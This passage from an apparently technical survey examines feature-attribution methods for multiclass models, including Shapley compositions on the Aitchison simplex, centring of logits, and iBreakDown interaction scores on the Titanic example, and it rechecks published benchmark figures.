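The same ambiguity affects models that people choose because they are easy to read. In a generalized additive model, each feature contributes to the prediction through its own curve, known as a shape function, and the model adds up the contributions. For two classes, one curve per feature is enough. If the curve for age rises, so does the predicted risk, and a doctor can check whether that makes sense. With more classes, each feature has a separate curve for each class, and the logit of class $k$ is

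$$z_k(x) = \sum_i f_{ik}(x_i)$$

The height of the curve, $f_{ik}(x_i)$, is then a relevance score, and no separate attribution method is needed.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* that these curves are not unique. By their equivalence proposition, the predictions don't change if the same function $g_i(x_i)$, whatever it is, is added to feature $i$'s curve for every class. The proof uses the same softmax cancellation, but $g(x)$ is now a sum of one function per feature so that the model stays additive.

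They illustrate the problem with six toy models that have one feature and three classes. In one model all three curves rise, in another all three fall, and in a third they oscillate. All six make identical predictions. As the feature increases, class A becomes steadily more probable, and B and C become less probable.

#### A misleading plot

Zhang and colleagues also trained an additive model on records of all live births in the United States in 2011, nearly four million in total. Its twelve classes are "alive", the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes of death. Existing software usually plots the curves relative to a base class, here "alive", by subtracting that class's curve from all the others.

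In the resulting plot for birthweight, the curves for all eleven categories of death fall as weight increases to 3,000 grams, so a low birthweight appears to raise the risk of every cause of death. A medical expert who saw this plot and a similar one for the Apgar score, a measure of a newborn's health, found them misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

The curves show each risk relative to the probability of survival, which is much lower for very small babies. Suppose that between a normal and a very low birthweight, the probability of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.75 and the probability of a fatal accident falls from 0.0010 to 0.0009. The ratio of fatal accidents to survival then rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0012, so the accident curve is higher at the low weight even though the risk of a fatal accident is lower.

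After Zhang and colleagues corrected the curves, they differed by cause of death. Smaller babies had a higher risk of dying from respiratory distress or complications of preterm birth, but only a slightly higher risk of sudden unexpected death, and the smallest had a lower risk of a fatal accident. The risk of dying from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns agreed with existing knowledge. The uncorrected plot is a convincing example of how a plot can mislead, but this is a single case study, and the researchers did not test whether readers generally understand the corrected curves better.

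The original plot shows how likely a cause of death is compared with survival, so reading it as the risk itself is a mistake.

#### Two axioms and a correction

Zhang and colleagues chose their correction by asking how people read the curves of a two-class model. Readers look at whether a curve rises or falls, and they notice sudden jumps. This led to two axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** wherever a feature's curve for a class rises or falls, the logarithm of that class's predicted probability must not move in the opposite direction on average. The average covers the cases that have that value of the feature.
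- **Smoothness:** among all the equivalent sets of curves, the chosen set must have the smallest total squared change, so that a jump appears only where the predictions require one.

Their method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability, looks for the smoothest set of curves that satisfies monotonicity. It works on the slopes of the curves, or on the steps between neighbouring values if the feature is not continuous. Let $a_k$ be the slope for class $k$ at some value of the feature, and let $s$ be the amount to add to every slope. For smoothness, the method minimises

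$$\sum_k (a_k + s)^2$$

Without the monotonicity axiom, the solution is $s = -\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the mean slope over the classes. This is the same subtraction as in DeepLIFT. The method checks whether this subtraction would make any class's slope disagree with the direction of its average log-probability, and if so, moves $s$ just far enough to prevent this. A suitable $s$ always exists because the classes with the highest slopes are also those whose log-probabilities rise fastest, so zero can always be placed between the rising and the falling classes.

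The yes-or-no feature that changes the logits by 2, 1 and −3 shows how the method differs from subtracting the class mean. Suppose it is the model's only feature and all three classes start with a probability of a third. The mean change is zero, so centring would leave the three steps as they are. But B becomes less probable, so its step must not be positive. The method therefore subtracts 1 from each step, which gives 1, 0 and −4. Each sign is now compatible with the change in probability, but the steps sum to −3.

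The method of Zhang and colleagues can therefore violate class zero-sum. When the monotonicity axiom requires no adjustment, the slopes sum to zero across classes, so the curves sum to a constant. Measuring every curve from the same baseline value of the feature makes that constant zero.

Their adjustment does not guarantee the right sign on an individual input. The monotonicity axiom concerns an average over many cases, but the same feature can make B less probable in one case and more probable in another, and a fixed curve can't show both. An average direction is reasonable for a plot that summarises the whole model, but an explanation of one prediction can use the probabilities for that input instead.

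Fixing the curves across classes leaves other ambiguities. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that one can add a constant to one feature's curve and subtract it from another's without changing the sum. Measuring every curve from a baseline removes this ambiguity, but the ambiguity caused by correlated features is harder to remove. In one of their simulations, two additive models with different sets of features had almost the same test error, 0.528 and 0.539, although one relied on a feature that the other did not use. We can't use centring to tell which model describes the data better, because it only changes how we describe a given model.

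### What centring discards

The main objection to subtracting the mean is that a feature may be evidence for all the classes. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs and horses, and visible fur raises all three logits by 2. The fur's centred scores are all zero, so it would not appear in an explanation based on them, even though it is a good reason to think the picture shows one of these animals.

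Zero is the correct score for explaining the classifier's choice, because the fur did not change any of the three probabilities. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients would also give the fur zero if applied to those probabilities. Centring never loses information about the predictions, because the softmax gives the same probabilities for centred and original logits.

The centred scores depend on which classes are available. If the classifier also has a class "truck", whose logit does not respond to fur, the mean change is 1.5. Fur then scores 0.5 for each animal and −1.5 for "truck". The original score for "cat" is 2 with or without the fourth class. Someone who wants to know what the network associates with cats may reasonably prefer a score that doesn't change when an unrelated class is added.

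Srinivas and Fleuret provide a more precise account of what might be lost. One can read each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint density of the input and the class. The logit then splits into three parts:

$$z_c(x) = \log p_c + \log p(x) + \log Z$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's implicit estimate of how common an input like $x$ is, and $Z$ is a constant that normalises the density. The last two terms are the same for every class, so centring removes them and leaves only $\log p_c$ minus its mean over the classes. This difference is the starting point for methods based on log-ratios of probabilities. On this reading, the fur might raise $p(x)$, because pictures with visible fur are common in the training data.

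The loss does not depend on $p(x)$, so only experiments can show whether it means anything in an ordinary classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra penalty that pushed its implicit density for each class towards that of the real images. The gradients of its logits became more structured and scored better as explanations, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. The penalty also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. They conjecture that ordinary training produces some of this match by accident, which would explain why logit gradients often look sensible.

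This is some evidence that logits contain useful information about the images, but it does not show that centring removes the useful part. The penalty acted on the density of each class, so it could have improved the differences between the classes as well as their common part. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that researchers need to rethink using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions, because these gradients capture information about the implicit density.

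A reader who wants both kinds of information can keep each feature's mean score across classes in a separate column. In the linear layer, the means are 4/3 for feature 1 and 2/3 for feature 2, which add up to the mean logit of 2. Adding these means back to the centred scores recovers the original scores. The centred columns explain how the classifier chose between the classes, and the extra column explains the mean logit, which the classifier's predictions do not determine.

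## Shapley compositions: attribution on log-ratios of probabilities

Subtracting the class mean makes logit scores sum to zero, but only after a method has computed the scores for each class separately. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, by Noé and colleagues, instead treats the predicted distribution as a single object in which only the ratios between class probabilities matter. Each feature's contribution is also a probability distribution, called a Shapley composition.

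The name comes from compositional data analysis, a branch of statistics for data made up of proportions, such as the share of each mineral in a rock. John Aitchison defined versions of addition, scaling and distance for the simplex, the set of all such proportions.

### Arithmetic with distributions

Perturbation takes the place of addition. It multiplies two distributions class by class and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

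$$(p \oplus q)_c = \frac{p_c\, q_c}{\sum_k p_k\, q_k}$$

For example, perturbing (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) by (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gives about (0.57, 0.21, 0.21). The second distribution gives A twice the probability of B, so the ratio of A to B doubles. Perturbing by the uniform distribution changes nothing, so it acts as zero. The reverse operation, written $\ominus$, divides instead of multiplying.

Bayes' rule has the same form, since perturbing a prior by the likelihoods gives the posterior. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) uses this to treat evidence about several hypotheses as additive, and calls the usual comparison of one class with all the rest suboptimal.

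Powering takes the place of multiplication by a number. The operation $\alpha \odot p$ raises every probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\alpha = 2$, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) becomes (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and the ratio of A to B goes from two to four.

The inner product provides lengths and angles. For $N$ classes it is

$$\langle p, q \rangle_A = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\, \log\frac{q_j}{q_k}$$

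The length of a distribution, $\sqrt{\langle p, p \rangle_A}$, is its distance from the uniform distribution.

### A feature's contribution as a distribution

Let $v(S)$ be the whole predicted distribution when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley composition of feature $i$ is the ordinary Shapley formula with the new operations:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \odot \bigoplus_{\pi} \Bigl[ v\bigl(\pi^{<i} \cup \{i\}\bigr) \ominus v\bigl(\pi^{<i}\bigr) \Bigr]$$

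Here $\pi$ runs over the $d!$ orders of the features, and $\pi^{<i}$ is the set of features that come before $i$.

In the made-up classifier with two features and three classes, if feature 1 arrives first, the ratio of A to B rises from 4/3 to 5/3, a factor of 1.25. If it arrives second, the ratio rises from 2.5 to 8, a factor of 3.2. The overall factor is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{1.25 \times 3.2} = 2$. The same calculation for A and C gives $\sqrt{1.875 \times 4.8} = 3$. Feature 1 therefore doubles the odds of A against B and triples the odds of A against C. Its Shapley composition has the proportions 6 : 3 : 2, or about (0.55, 0.27, 0.18). For feature 2 the proportions are 6 : 2 : 3.

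Multiplying the baseline by both contributions, then normalizing, should reproduce the prediction. The products are 0.4 × 6 × 6 = 14.4 for A, 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 1.8 for B and 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 18, gives the predicted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

### Both sums in centred log-ratio coordinates

A Shapley composition always sums to one, so it doesn't look like a row of scores that sum to zero. To get such a row, take logarithms and subtract their mean:

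$$\text{clr}(p)_c = \log p_c - \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \log p_k$$

This is the centred log-ratio. It compares each probability with the geometric mean of all of them. If we use $r(i,c) = \text{clr}(\varphi_i)_c$ as the relevance scores, both rules hold:

1. The centred log-ratios of any distribution sum to zero, because we have subtracted their mean. Each feature's scores therefore satisfy class zero-sum.
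2. Logarithms turn products into sums, and centring removes the rescaling factor, so $\text{clr}(p \oplus q) = \text{clr}(p) + \text{clr}(q)$. The Shapley compositions together take the base distribution to the prediction. Their scores for class $c$ therefore sum to $\text{clr}(f(x))_c - \text{clr}(b)_c$, where $b$ is the base distribution. This is baseline completeness.

For the made-up classifier, the coordinate of class A is 0.19 with neither feature, 0.48 with either one alone and 1.39 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.28 if it comes first and 0.91 if it comes second, and the average is 0.60. The full table is:

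| Centred log-ratio scores | Class A | Class B | Class C | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Column total | 1.19 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Change from baseline | 1.19 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

(The unrounded entries for class A are 0.597, which is why they total 1.19 rather than 1.20.)

The Shapley values on probabilities were 0.20, −0.05 and −0.15 for feature 1. The log-ratio scores have the same signs and put the classes in the same order, but the score for C is five times the score for B instead of three times. The probability scores show that feature 1 adds 0.2 to A's probability on average, while differences between log-ratio scores show how it changes the odds. For A and B the difference is 0.69, the logarithm of 2.

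A class's log-ratio score can also change when its probability does not. Adding feature 1 first leaves the probability of B at 0.3 but raises B's coordinate by 0.06, because the fall in C's probability lowers the geometric mean.

This is the sign problem of centred logits again, because for a softmax classifier the centred log-ratio of a class is its centred logit. The scores in the table are therefore the Shapley values of the logits after subtracting their mean across classes, as long as both calculations remove features in the same way. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (Yamada, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection between the simplex and logits that are only fixed up to a common shift. The Shapley composition also provides a reason for centring that doesn't depend on the logits, and a way to treat a feature's scores as one vector.

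If the output is instead the log-odds of each class against the rest, the Shapley values of feature 1 are 0.90, −0.41 and −0.94, which sum to −0.45 rather than zero. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* uses this one-versus-rest approach for naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that the features are independent within each class. The approach also requires the assumption that the features are independent within the pooled group of all the other classes. Log-ratios between individual classes don't require this, because each is already a sum of one term per feature.

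### The uniqueness theorem

Noé and colleagues state that the Shapley composition is the only contribution with three properties:

- **Linearity:** if a model's output is $(\alpha \odot f) \oplus (\beta \odot g)$, the contribution of feature $i$ is $(\alpha \odot \varphi_i(f)) \oplus (\beta \odot \varphi_i(g))$.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect when added to any set of other features get the same composition.
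- **Efficiency:** perturbing the base distribution by all the contributions gives the prediction.

The proof follows the same steps as that of Biccari and colleagues, with distributions in place of numbers:

1. Split the change from the base distribution into parts, one for each set $T$ of features, that appear only when all of $T$ is present. In the made-up classifier, feature 1 by itself multiplies the three probabilities by 1.25, 1 and 0.67. Feature 2 by itself multiplies them by 1.25, 0.67 and 1. When both are present there is a further factor of 1.28, 0.5 and 0.5.
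2. Give the uniform distribution, which has no effect, to every feature outside $T$.
3. By symmetry, the features in $T$ share their part equally, and by efficiency their shares must combine to the whole part. With two features, each gets the square root of the joint factor, which has the proportions 1.6 : 1 : 1.
4. By linearity, combine each feature's shares. For feature 1 this gives 1.25 × 1.6 = 2 for A, 1 for B and 0.67 for C, or 6 : 3 : 2 again.

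The published proof derives step 2 from linearity and efficiency, but these don't imply it. Equal division, which gives each of the $d$ features the composition $\frac{1}{d} \odot (f(x) \ominus b)$, satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency, yet it gives credit to a feature that never changes the prediction. The dummy axiom, which Biccari and colleagues list separately, rules this out. With that axiom added, the proof works and the Shapley composition is unique.

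### Contributions as arrows

Three centred log-ratios that sum to zero contain only two independent numbers, so three-class distributions fit on a flat plot. Noé and colleagues use isometric log-ratio coordinates, which preserve the lengths and angles of the Aitchison geometry. One possible pair is

$$u_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \log \frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad u_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}}\, \log \frac{\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_C}$$

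The first coordinate compares A with B, and the second compares C with the geometric mean of A and B. The made-up classifier starts at (0.20, 0.12). Feature 1 moves it by (0.49, 0.61) and feature 2 by (0.78, 0.12), and it ends at (1.47, 0.85). Both arrows have a length of 0.79, but the angle between them is about 43 degrees, because feature 1 mainly pushes away from C and feature 2 mainly pushes away from B. A reader who sees only the scores for class A can't tell the two features apart. (Another choice of coordinates would rotate or reflect the plot, but the lengths and angles would stay the same. The rows sum to zero only in the centred version, which has one coordinate per class.)

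Noé and colleagues apply this to Iris, a standard dataset for classifying irises into three species by the length and width of their sepals and petals. Their classifier is a support vector machine with probabilistic outputs. For one versicolor flower, it predicts probabilities of 0.01 for setosa, 0.83 for versicolor and 0.16 for virginica. The arrows for petal width and petal length are the longest, and they move the prediction from the base distribution into the region where versicolor is most probable.

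For comparison, the paper shows ordinary Shapley values for the same flower as three bar charts, one per species. To find out whether petal width separates versicolor from virginica or only from setosa, a reader would have to compare bars across charts with different scales. In the arrow plot, the direction of one arrow shows this. In the paper's synthetic example, one feature's arrow is at right angles to the direction of class 3. That feature makes class 1 the most probable at the expense of class 2 and leaves the relative weight of class 3 unchanged.

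However, the comparison changes both the type of plot and the scale, because the bar charts show attributions for probabilities and the arrows show attributions for log-ratios. Three bar charts of centred log-ratio scores would contain all the information in the arrow plot. The arrow plot makes relationships between the classes easier to see, but the information about odds comes from the log-ratio scale.

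Plots become less useful as the number of classes grows. Noé and colleagues also explain classifiers of handwritten digits with four and with ten classes. Four classes need three dimensions, and ten need nine, which is too many for a single plot. Readers can still compare the lengths of the arrows to see which features matter most, but length doesn't show direction. Noé and colleagues criticize earlier work by Utkin and colleagues for the same reason, because it scores a feature by the statistical distance between predictions.

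To recover the direction, they define a class-composition for each class, an arrow of length one that points towards that class and equally away from all the others. Projecting a feature's arrow onto it measures how strongly the feature favours that class. The projection equals the centred log-ratio score multiplied by $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, a factor of about 1.05 with ten classes.

Another option is to choose coordinates to suit a particular question. One can split the classes into two groups and keep splitting each group until every class stands alone, with one coordinate per split comparing the two sides. For digits, one coordinate could compare 3 with 8, and the features' scores on it would show what separates those two digits, regardless of the other eight.

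### Zeros, tiny probabilities and the base distribution

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method excludes predictions that give any class a probability of exactly zero. In theory, a softmax never produces a zero probability, but a decision tree can. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the calculation possible, but the scores then depend on that number.

Very small probabilities can also dominate the scores. If a feature lowers the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.000001, while A and B share the rest equally, A and B each gain only 0.0005. Yet the feature's scores are 2.30, 2.30 and −4.61, much larger than the total change of 1.19, −0.60 and −0.60 in the made-up classifier, where the probability of A doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. Because the log-ratio scale avoids saturation, it gives full weight to a symptom that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 2%, but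 also just as much weight to differences between diseases that a doctor has already ruled out.

Noé and colleagues define the base distribution as the average prediction in the Aitchison geometry, which is a rescaled geometric mean. This average can give a class a higher probability than any of the predictions did. For example, the ordinary average of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), but their rescaled geometric mean is about (0.476, 0.476, 0.048). Class C starts at almost 5%, although both predictions gave it 1%, so its scores include a fall from a level that the classifier never predicted.

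Their definition also removes features by averaging over cases that match the input in the remaining features. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that this can give credit to features the model ignores.

### How often a feature flips the class

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, also explain the whole distribution, but they ask how likely a feature is to change the predicted class. They add noise to the logits so that each class has the highest logit with its softmax probability. They then compare the predicted class with and without the feature, using the same noise, and average over the sets of other features as Shapley values do. For feature 1 in the made-up classifier, this gives a 13.4% chance of a flip from C to A, 6.6% from B to A and 1.6% from C to B. Overall, class A gains 20 percentage points, B loses 5 and C loses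 15, which are the ordinary Shapley values on probabilities. They prove that the net flips always equal these Shapley values, so they satisfy both class zero-sum and baseline completeness.

Flip probabilities show effects that cancel out in the net scores. Suppose either of two features alone turns an output on, but both together turn it off. Each feature's Shapley value is zero because adding it raises the output in one order and lowers it in the other, yet adding it flips the output every time. Shapley compositions also average changes, so opposite effects can cancel in them too. On Iris, ranking the features by their probability of causing any flip gave a different order from ranking them by their summed absolute Shapley values for around 80% of the training examples. But flip probabilities can't replace log-ratios for every purpose, since a feature that raises a disease's probability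 from 0.1% to 2% will rarely flip the prediction.

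## The Titanic passenger: what single-feature scores do to an interaction

Averaging over orders, as Shapley values do, can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) give an example in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts from age, sex and ticket class whether a Titanic passenger survived. For a two-year-old boy in second class, the forest predicts a 0.964 probability of survival. They explained this prediction in several ways, and the score for second class was positive in some explanations and negative in others.

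### Two orders, two explanations

Break Down, an earlier method by Staniak and Biecek, uses one order instead of averaging over all of them. It starts from the model's average prediction over the data. It then gives every passenger in the data the boy's value for one feature, then for a second, and so on. Each feature's score is the change in the average prediction at its step. The published scores imply these averages:

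| Features set to the boy's values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.408 |
| Sex | 0.218 |
| Sex and class | 0.152 |
| Sex and age | 0.484 |
| All three | 0.964 |

The score for passenger class depends on whether it comes before or after age, though both explanations correctly describe the same forest. If class comes before age, its score is 0.152 − 0.218, or about −0.07, and second class seems to have lowered the boy's chances. If class comes after age, its score is 0.964 − 0.484 = 0.48, and it seems to be the main reason for the prediction.

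Gosiewska and Biecek compare the two orders with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the forest's outputs for artificial passengers similar to the boy:

| | Sex | Class | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down (sex, class, age) | −0.190 | −0.066 | 0.812 | 0.556 |
| Break Down (sex, age, class) | −0.190 | 0.480 | 0.266 | 0.556 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 | 0.22 |

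SHAP's score of 0.24 for passenger class is an average over six orders of adding the features. The average alone doesn't show that second class lowers the average prediction in one order and raises it by 0.48 in another.

LIME gives passenger class a score of −0.03, and its signs for sex and age differ from those of the other methods. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that interactions may explain the differences between methods, but they point out that LIME's results also depend on how it samples the artificial cases and defines similarity. LIME's different scores are therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than the difference between the two Break Down results, where only the feature order changes.

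### Why the order matters only when features interact

Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when the features in $S$ have the boy's values, and write $s$, $c$ and $a$ for sex, class and age. The difference between the two scores for class is

$$\bigl[v(\{s,a,c\}) - v(\{s,a\})\bigr] - \bigl[v(\{s,c\}) - v(\{s\})\bigr] = 0.480 - (-0.066) = 0.546$$

This is the interaction between age and class once sex is fixed. The two scores for age also differ by 0.546 (0.812 − 0.266). Whichever of the two features comes second gets the whole interaction.

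If no features interact, each one adds the same amount whenever it arrives, so every order gives the same scores.

The passenger records suggest why the forest learned this interaction. The book chapter *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)* gives the survival rates for males, counting those aged 16 or under as boys:

| | Boys | Men | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
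| Other classes | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
| All classes | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

The overall survival rate is 20.5%. Second class lowers the rate by 7 percentage points if we consider it first and raises it by 51 points if we consider it after age. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 58 points. (The chapter gives 57 because its text has 90.7% where its table has 91.7%.) This large difference depends on data from only twelve boys.

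### How iBreakDown finds a pair

Gosiewska and Biecek propose giving interacting features a joint score. Their method, iBreakDown, has five steps:

1. **Single scores.** For each feature $i$, give every row of the data the value from the input being explained. The change in the average prediction is $\Delta_i$.
2. **Pair scores.** Do the same for two features at once, which gives $\Delta_{ij}$.
3. **Interaction terms.** Subtract the two single scores from the pair score:

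$$\Delta^I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

4. **Ordering.** Sort the single scores and the interaction terms in one list by absolute size.
5. **Final path.** Go down the list and add each entry whose features are not yet in the path. Its score is the change in the average prediction when it joins the features already there.

The interaction terms determine only the order and which features form pairs. A pair's final score is its whole joint effect, including the two features' separate effects.

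The chapter works through these steps for a different forest, with seven features, and an eight-year-old boy in first class with a fare of 72. The forest's average prediction is 0.235. The top of the sorted list looks like this:

| Entry | Change in the average when set alone | Size used for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Fare and class | 0.098 | 0.231 (interaction −0.231) |
| Class | 0.185 | 0.185 |
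| Fare and age | 0.249 | 0.164 (interaction −0.164) |
| Fare | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Sex | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Age and class | 0.355 | 0.100 (interaction −0.100) |

Age enters the path first, followed by fare and class as a pair. Their negative interaction makes sense because a fare of 72 is high for the ship but below the median for first class, so the two values together indicate a cheap first-class ticket. The entries for class alone, fare alone, and age with either of them then drop out because the path already contains their features. Sex and the three remaining features follow.

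The final scores are 0.269 for age, 0.039 for fare and class combined, −0.083 for sex and −0.038 for the other three features combined. Adding their sum, 0.187, to the average of 0.235 gives the prediction of 0.422.

The path shows one interaction but hides age's interactions with fare and with class, because each feature can appear in only one entry. The hidden interactions still affect the result, since fare and class raise the average by 0.098 on their own but by only 0.039 after age.

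### The 53.5-point pair

For the two-year-old in second class, iBreakDown pairs age with class. Gosiewska and Biecek report that the pair raises his chance of survival by 53.5 percentage points. Their plot has one bar for the pair and one for sex.

This number doesn't follow from the two Break Down orders, in which sex comes first. After sex, age and class together raise the average from 0.218 to 0.964, or by 74.6 points. A joint effect of 53.5 points fits these numbers only if age and class come before sex. Sex must then contribute the remaining 2.1 points of the 55.6-point total rise.

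If so, the score for sex also depends on the order. Being male lowers the average prediction by 19 points when sex comes first, but slightly raises it when sex comes after the boy's age and class. The pair's score is 53.5 points if it comes before sex and 74.6 if it comes after. iBreakDown doesn't have to choose between −0.07 and 0.48 for class, but its explanation still depends on an order because sex interacts with the pair.

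With sex fixed, the interaction is 54.6 points. The 53.5 points measure something different, and the two numbers are close only by coincidence. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that showing separate effects and the interaction as a single value is a limitation, and would like future plots to separate them.

### What the example says about completeness

Each iBreakDown score is one step along a single path, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. iBreakDown keeps this baseline completeness but doesn't require every feature to have its own score. The Titanic example shows a problem with dividing the total among single features, not with having scores add up to a total.

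Harbecke and Alt cite the paper in their case against completeness, but it supports them only in part. A method that satisfies completeness and scores age and class separately has to split an effect that belongs to both. But dropping completeness while keeping single-feature scores, as OLM does, doesn't help much. Occlusion would give age 0.81 and class 0.48, which total 1.29, more than any probability, because it counts the interaction twice. Someone who wants to know how age and class work together still needs a score for the pair.

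### Pairs and the class zero-sum rule

With two classes, iBreakDown also satisfies class zero-sum. The effects on survival and death differ only in sign, so the sorted list is the same for both.

With three or more classes, the rule can fail. iBreakDown's *local interactions*, the function for these explanations in the published R package, builds a separate path for each class. In the made-up classifier with two features and three classes, the single scores for class A are 0.1 each and the interaction is 0.2, so the features enter as a pair. For B and C, the interaction has the same size as the larger single score. If ties go to the single feature, the result is:

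| iBreakDown with separate paths | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Feature 2 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Features 1 and 2 as a pair | 0.4 | – | – |
| Column total | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Every column sums to the total that baseline completeness requires, but no row sums to zero. A reader who looks up feature 1 finds evidence against B and C but no entry for A.

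Using one path for all the classes would solve the problem, because every step would then subtract one set of class probabilities from another. The iBreakDown package already does this in *local attributions*, its function for explanations that use single features without pairs, which ranks the features once by the root-mean-square change across all the classes.

### Recounting the benchmark

The Titanic boy is one case, so Gosiewska and Biecek also tested how often interactions occur. They took 28 two-class data sets from OpenML, a public collection. On each data set they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models (sums of many small decision trees) with maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. They explained 50 predictions from each model with iBreakDown, 5,600 in total.

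They report that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, and conclude that interactions appear in the majority. Their own tables don't support this. The tables list how many explanations had no interaction, one, two, and so on, for every model and data set. Adding them up gives:

| Model | No interaction | At least one | Share with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 | 1,195 | 205 | 15% |
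| Boosting, depth 2 | 934 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 750 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 685 | 715 | 51% |
| All models | 3,564 | 2,036 | 36% |

The correct share is about 36%, or 44% without the depth-1 models, which are supposed to have no interactions. Counting models instead of explanations gives 73%, since 82 of the 112 models had at least one explanation with an interaction. That is closer to the published 71% but still doesn't match it.

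The tables do support the more modest claim that models able to represent more complex interactions tend to have more of them in their explanations. For random forests, just over half of the explanations contain an interaction. The clearest case is the artificial data set monks-problems-2, where models with interactions also predicted better. All 50 explanations of the random forest and of the depth-3 model contained an interaction, compared with 18 for the depth-2 model and none for the depth-1 model.

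Even 36% is not a good estimate of how often single-feature scores mislead. A pair can enter the path only if its interaction is at least as large as both of its single scores, since otherwise one of the features enters first. This rule would exclude the interaction of −0.164 between age and fare in the first-class example. But there is no minimum size, so two features with single scores of 0.001 and an interaction of 0.002 count as a pair, even though these values are too small to matter to a reader.

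According to the chapter, the procedure uses no test of statistical significance and may make errors in small samples. The package has a setting that multiplies the size of the interactions before sorting. A higher value makes pairs appear more often in explanations without changing the model, and an example in the iBreakDown documentation sets it to 500.

### Interactions in models that should have none

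A tree of depth 1 splits on a single feature, so a boosting model made of such trees is a sum of one-feature functions. Yet 205 of the 1,400 explanations of these models contained an interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data.

This is plausible because they define the single score with a conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_i = x_i^*]$, the average prediction over cases that share the input's value $x_i^*$ for feature $i$. Suppose a model returns $x_1 + x_2$, and the two features are both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The average prediction is 1. Among the cases with $x_1 = 1$ it is 2, so feature 1 scores 1, and so does feature 2. The pair also scores 1, so subtracting the two single scores leaves an interaction of −1, even though the model only adds the features.

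But their algorithm computes something else. It overwrites the feature's value in every row and leaves the other features alone, and the code of iBreakDown does the same. For an additive model $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$, overwriting gives

$$\Delta_i = g_i(x_i^*) - \overline{g_i}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j, \qquad \Delta^I_{ij} = 0$$

where $\overline{g_i}$ is the average of $g_i$ over the data. The interaction is zero however strongly the features are correlated. In the example with $x_1 + x_2$, overwriting $x_1$ with 1 raises the average from 1 to 1.5, so each feature scores 0.5 and the pair scores 1. Correlation alone therefore can't produce these interactions if the explained output is additive.

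The explained output may not be additive, however. A boosting classifier usually adds up its trees on the log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability with a sigmoid. Suppose that the probability at the baseline is 0.01 and that each of two features multiplies the odds by 20:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| Either feature alone | 0.168 | −1.60 |
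| Both features | 0.802 | 1.40 |
| Single score | 0.158 | 3.00 |
| Interaction | 0.475 | 0 |

iBreakDown would report a single pair with a score of 0.79 if it explained the probability, and two separate features with scores of 3.00 each if it explained the log-odds. Whether the features interact depends on the scale, although the model is the same.

The package documentation does not make this distinction. The example for iBreakDown's *break_down_uncertainty*, a function that shows how much the scores vary between orders, treats a logistic regression as an additive model whose scores do not vary. This is true of its log-odds but generally not of its probabilities.

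Gosiewska and Biecek don't specify which scale the benchmark used. The scale could explain some of the 205 cases, but probably not all. In 20 of the 28 data sets, none of the depth-1 explanations had an interaction. On a data set of spam emails, all 50 depth-1 explanations had at least four interactions, while none of the depth-2 explanations had any. Both models learned from the same correlated features, and a sigmoid would affect both. Rounding error could produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Two features that a model never uses have single scores of zero, so with no minimum size for an interaction, even a tiny numerical error could make them count as an interacting pair.

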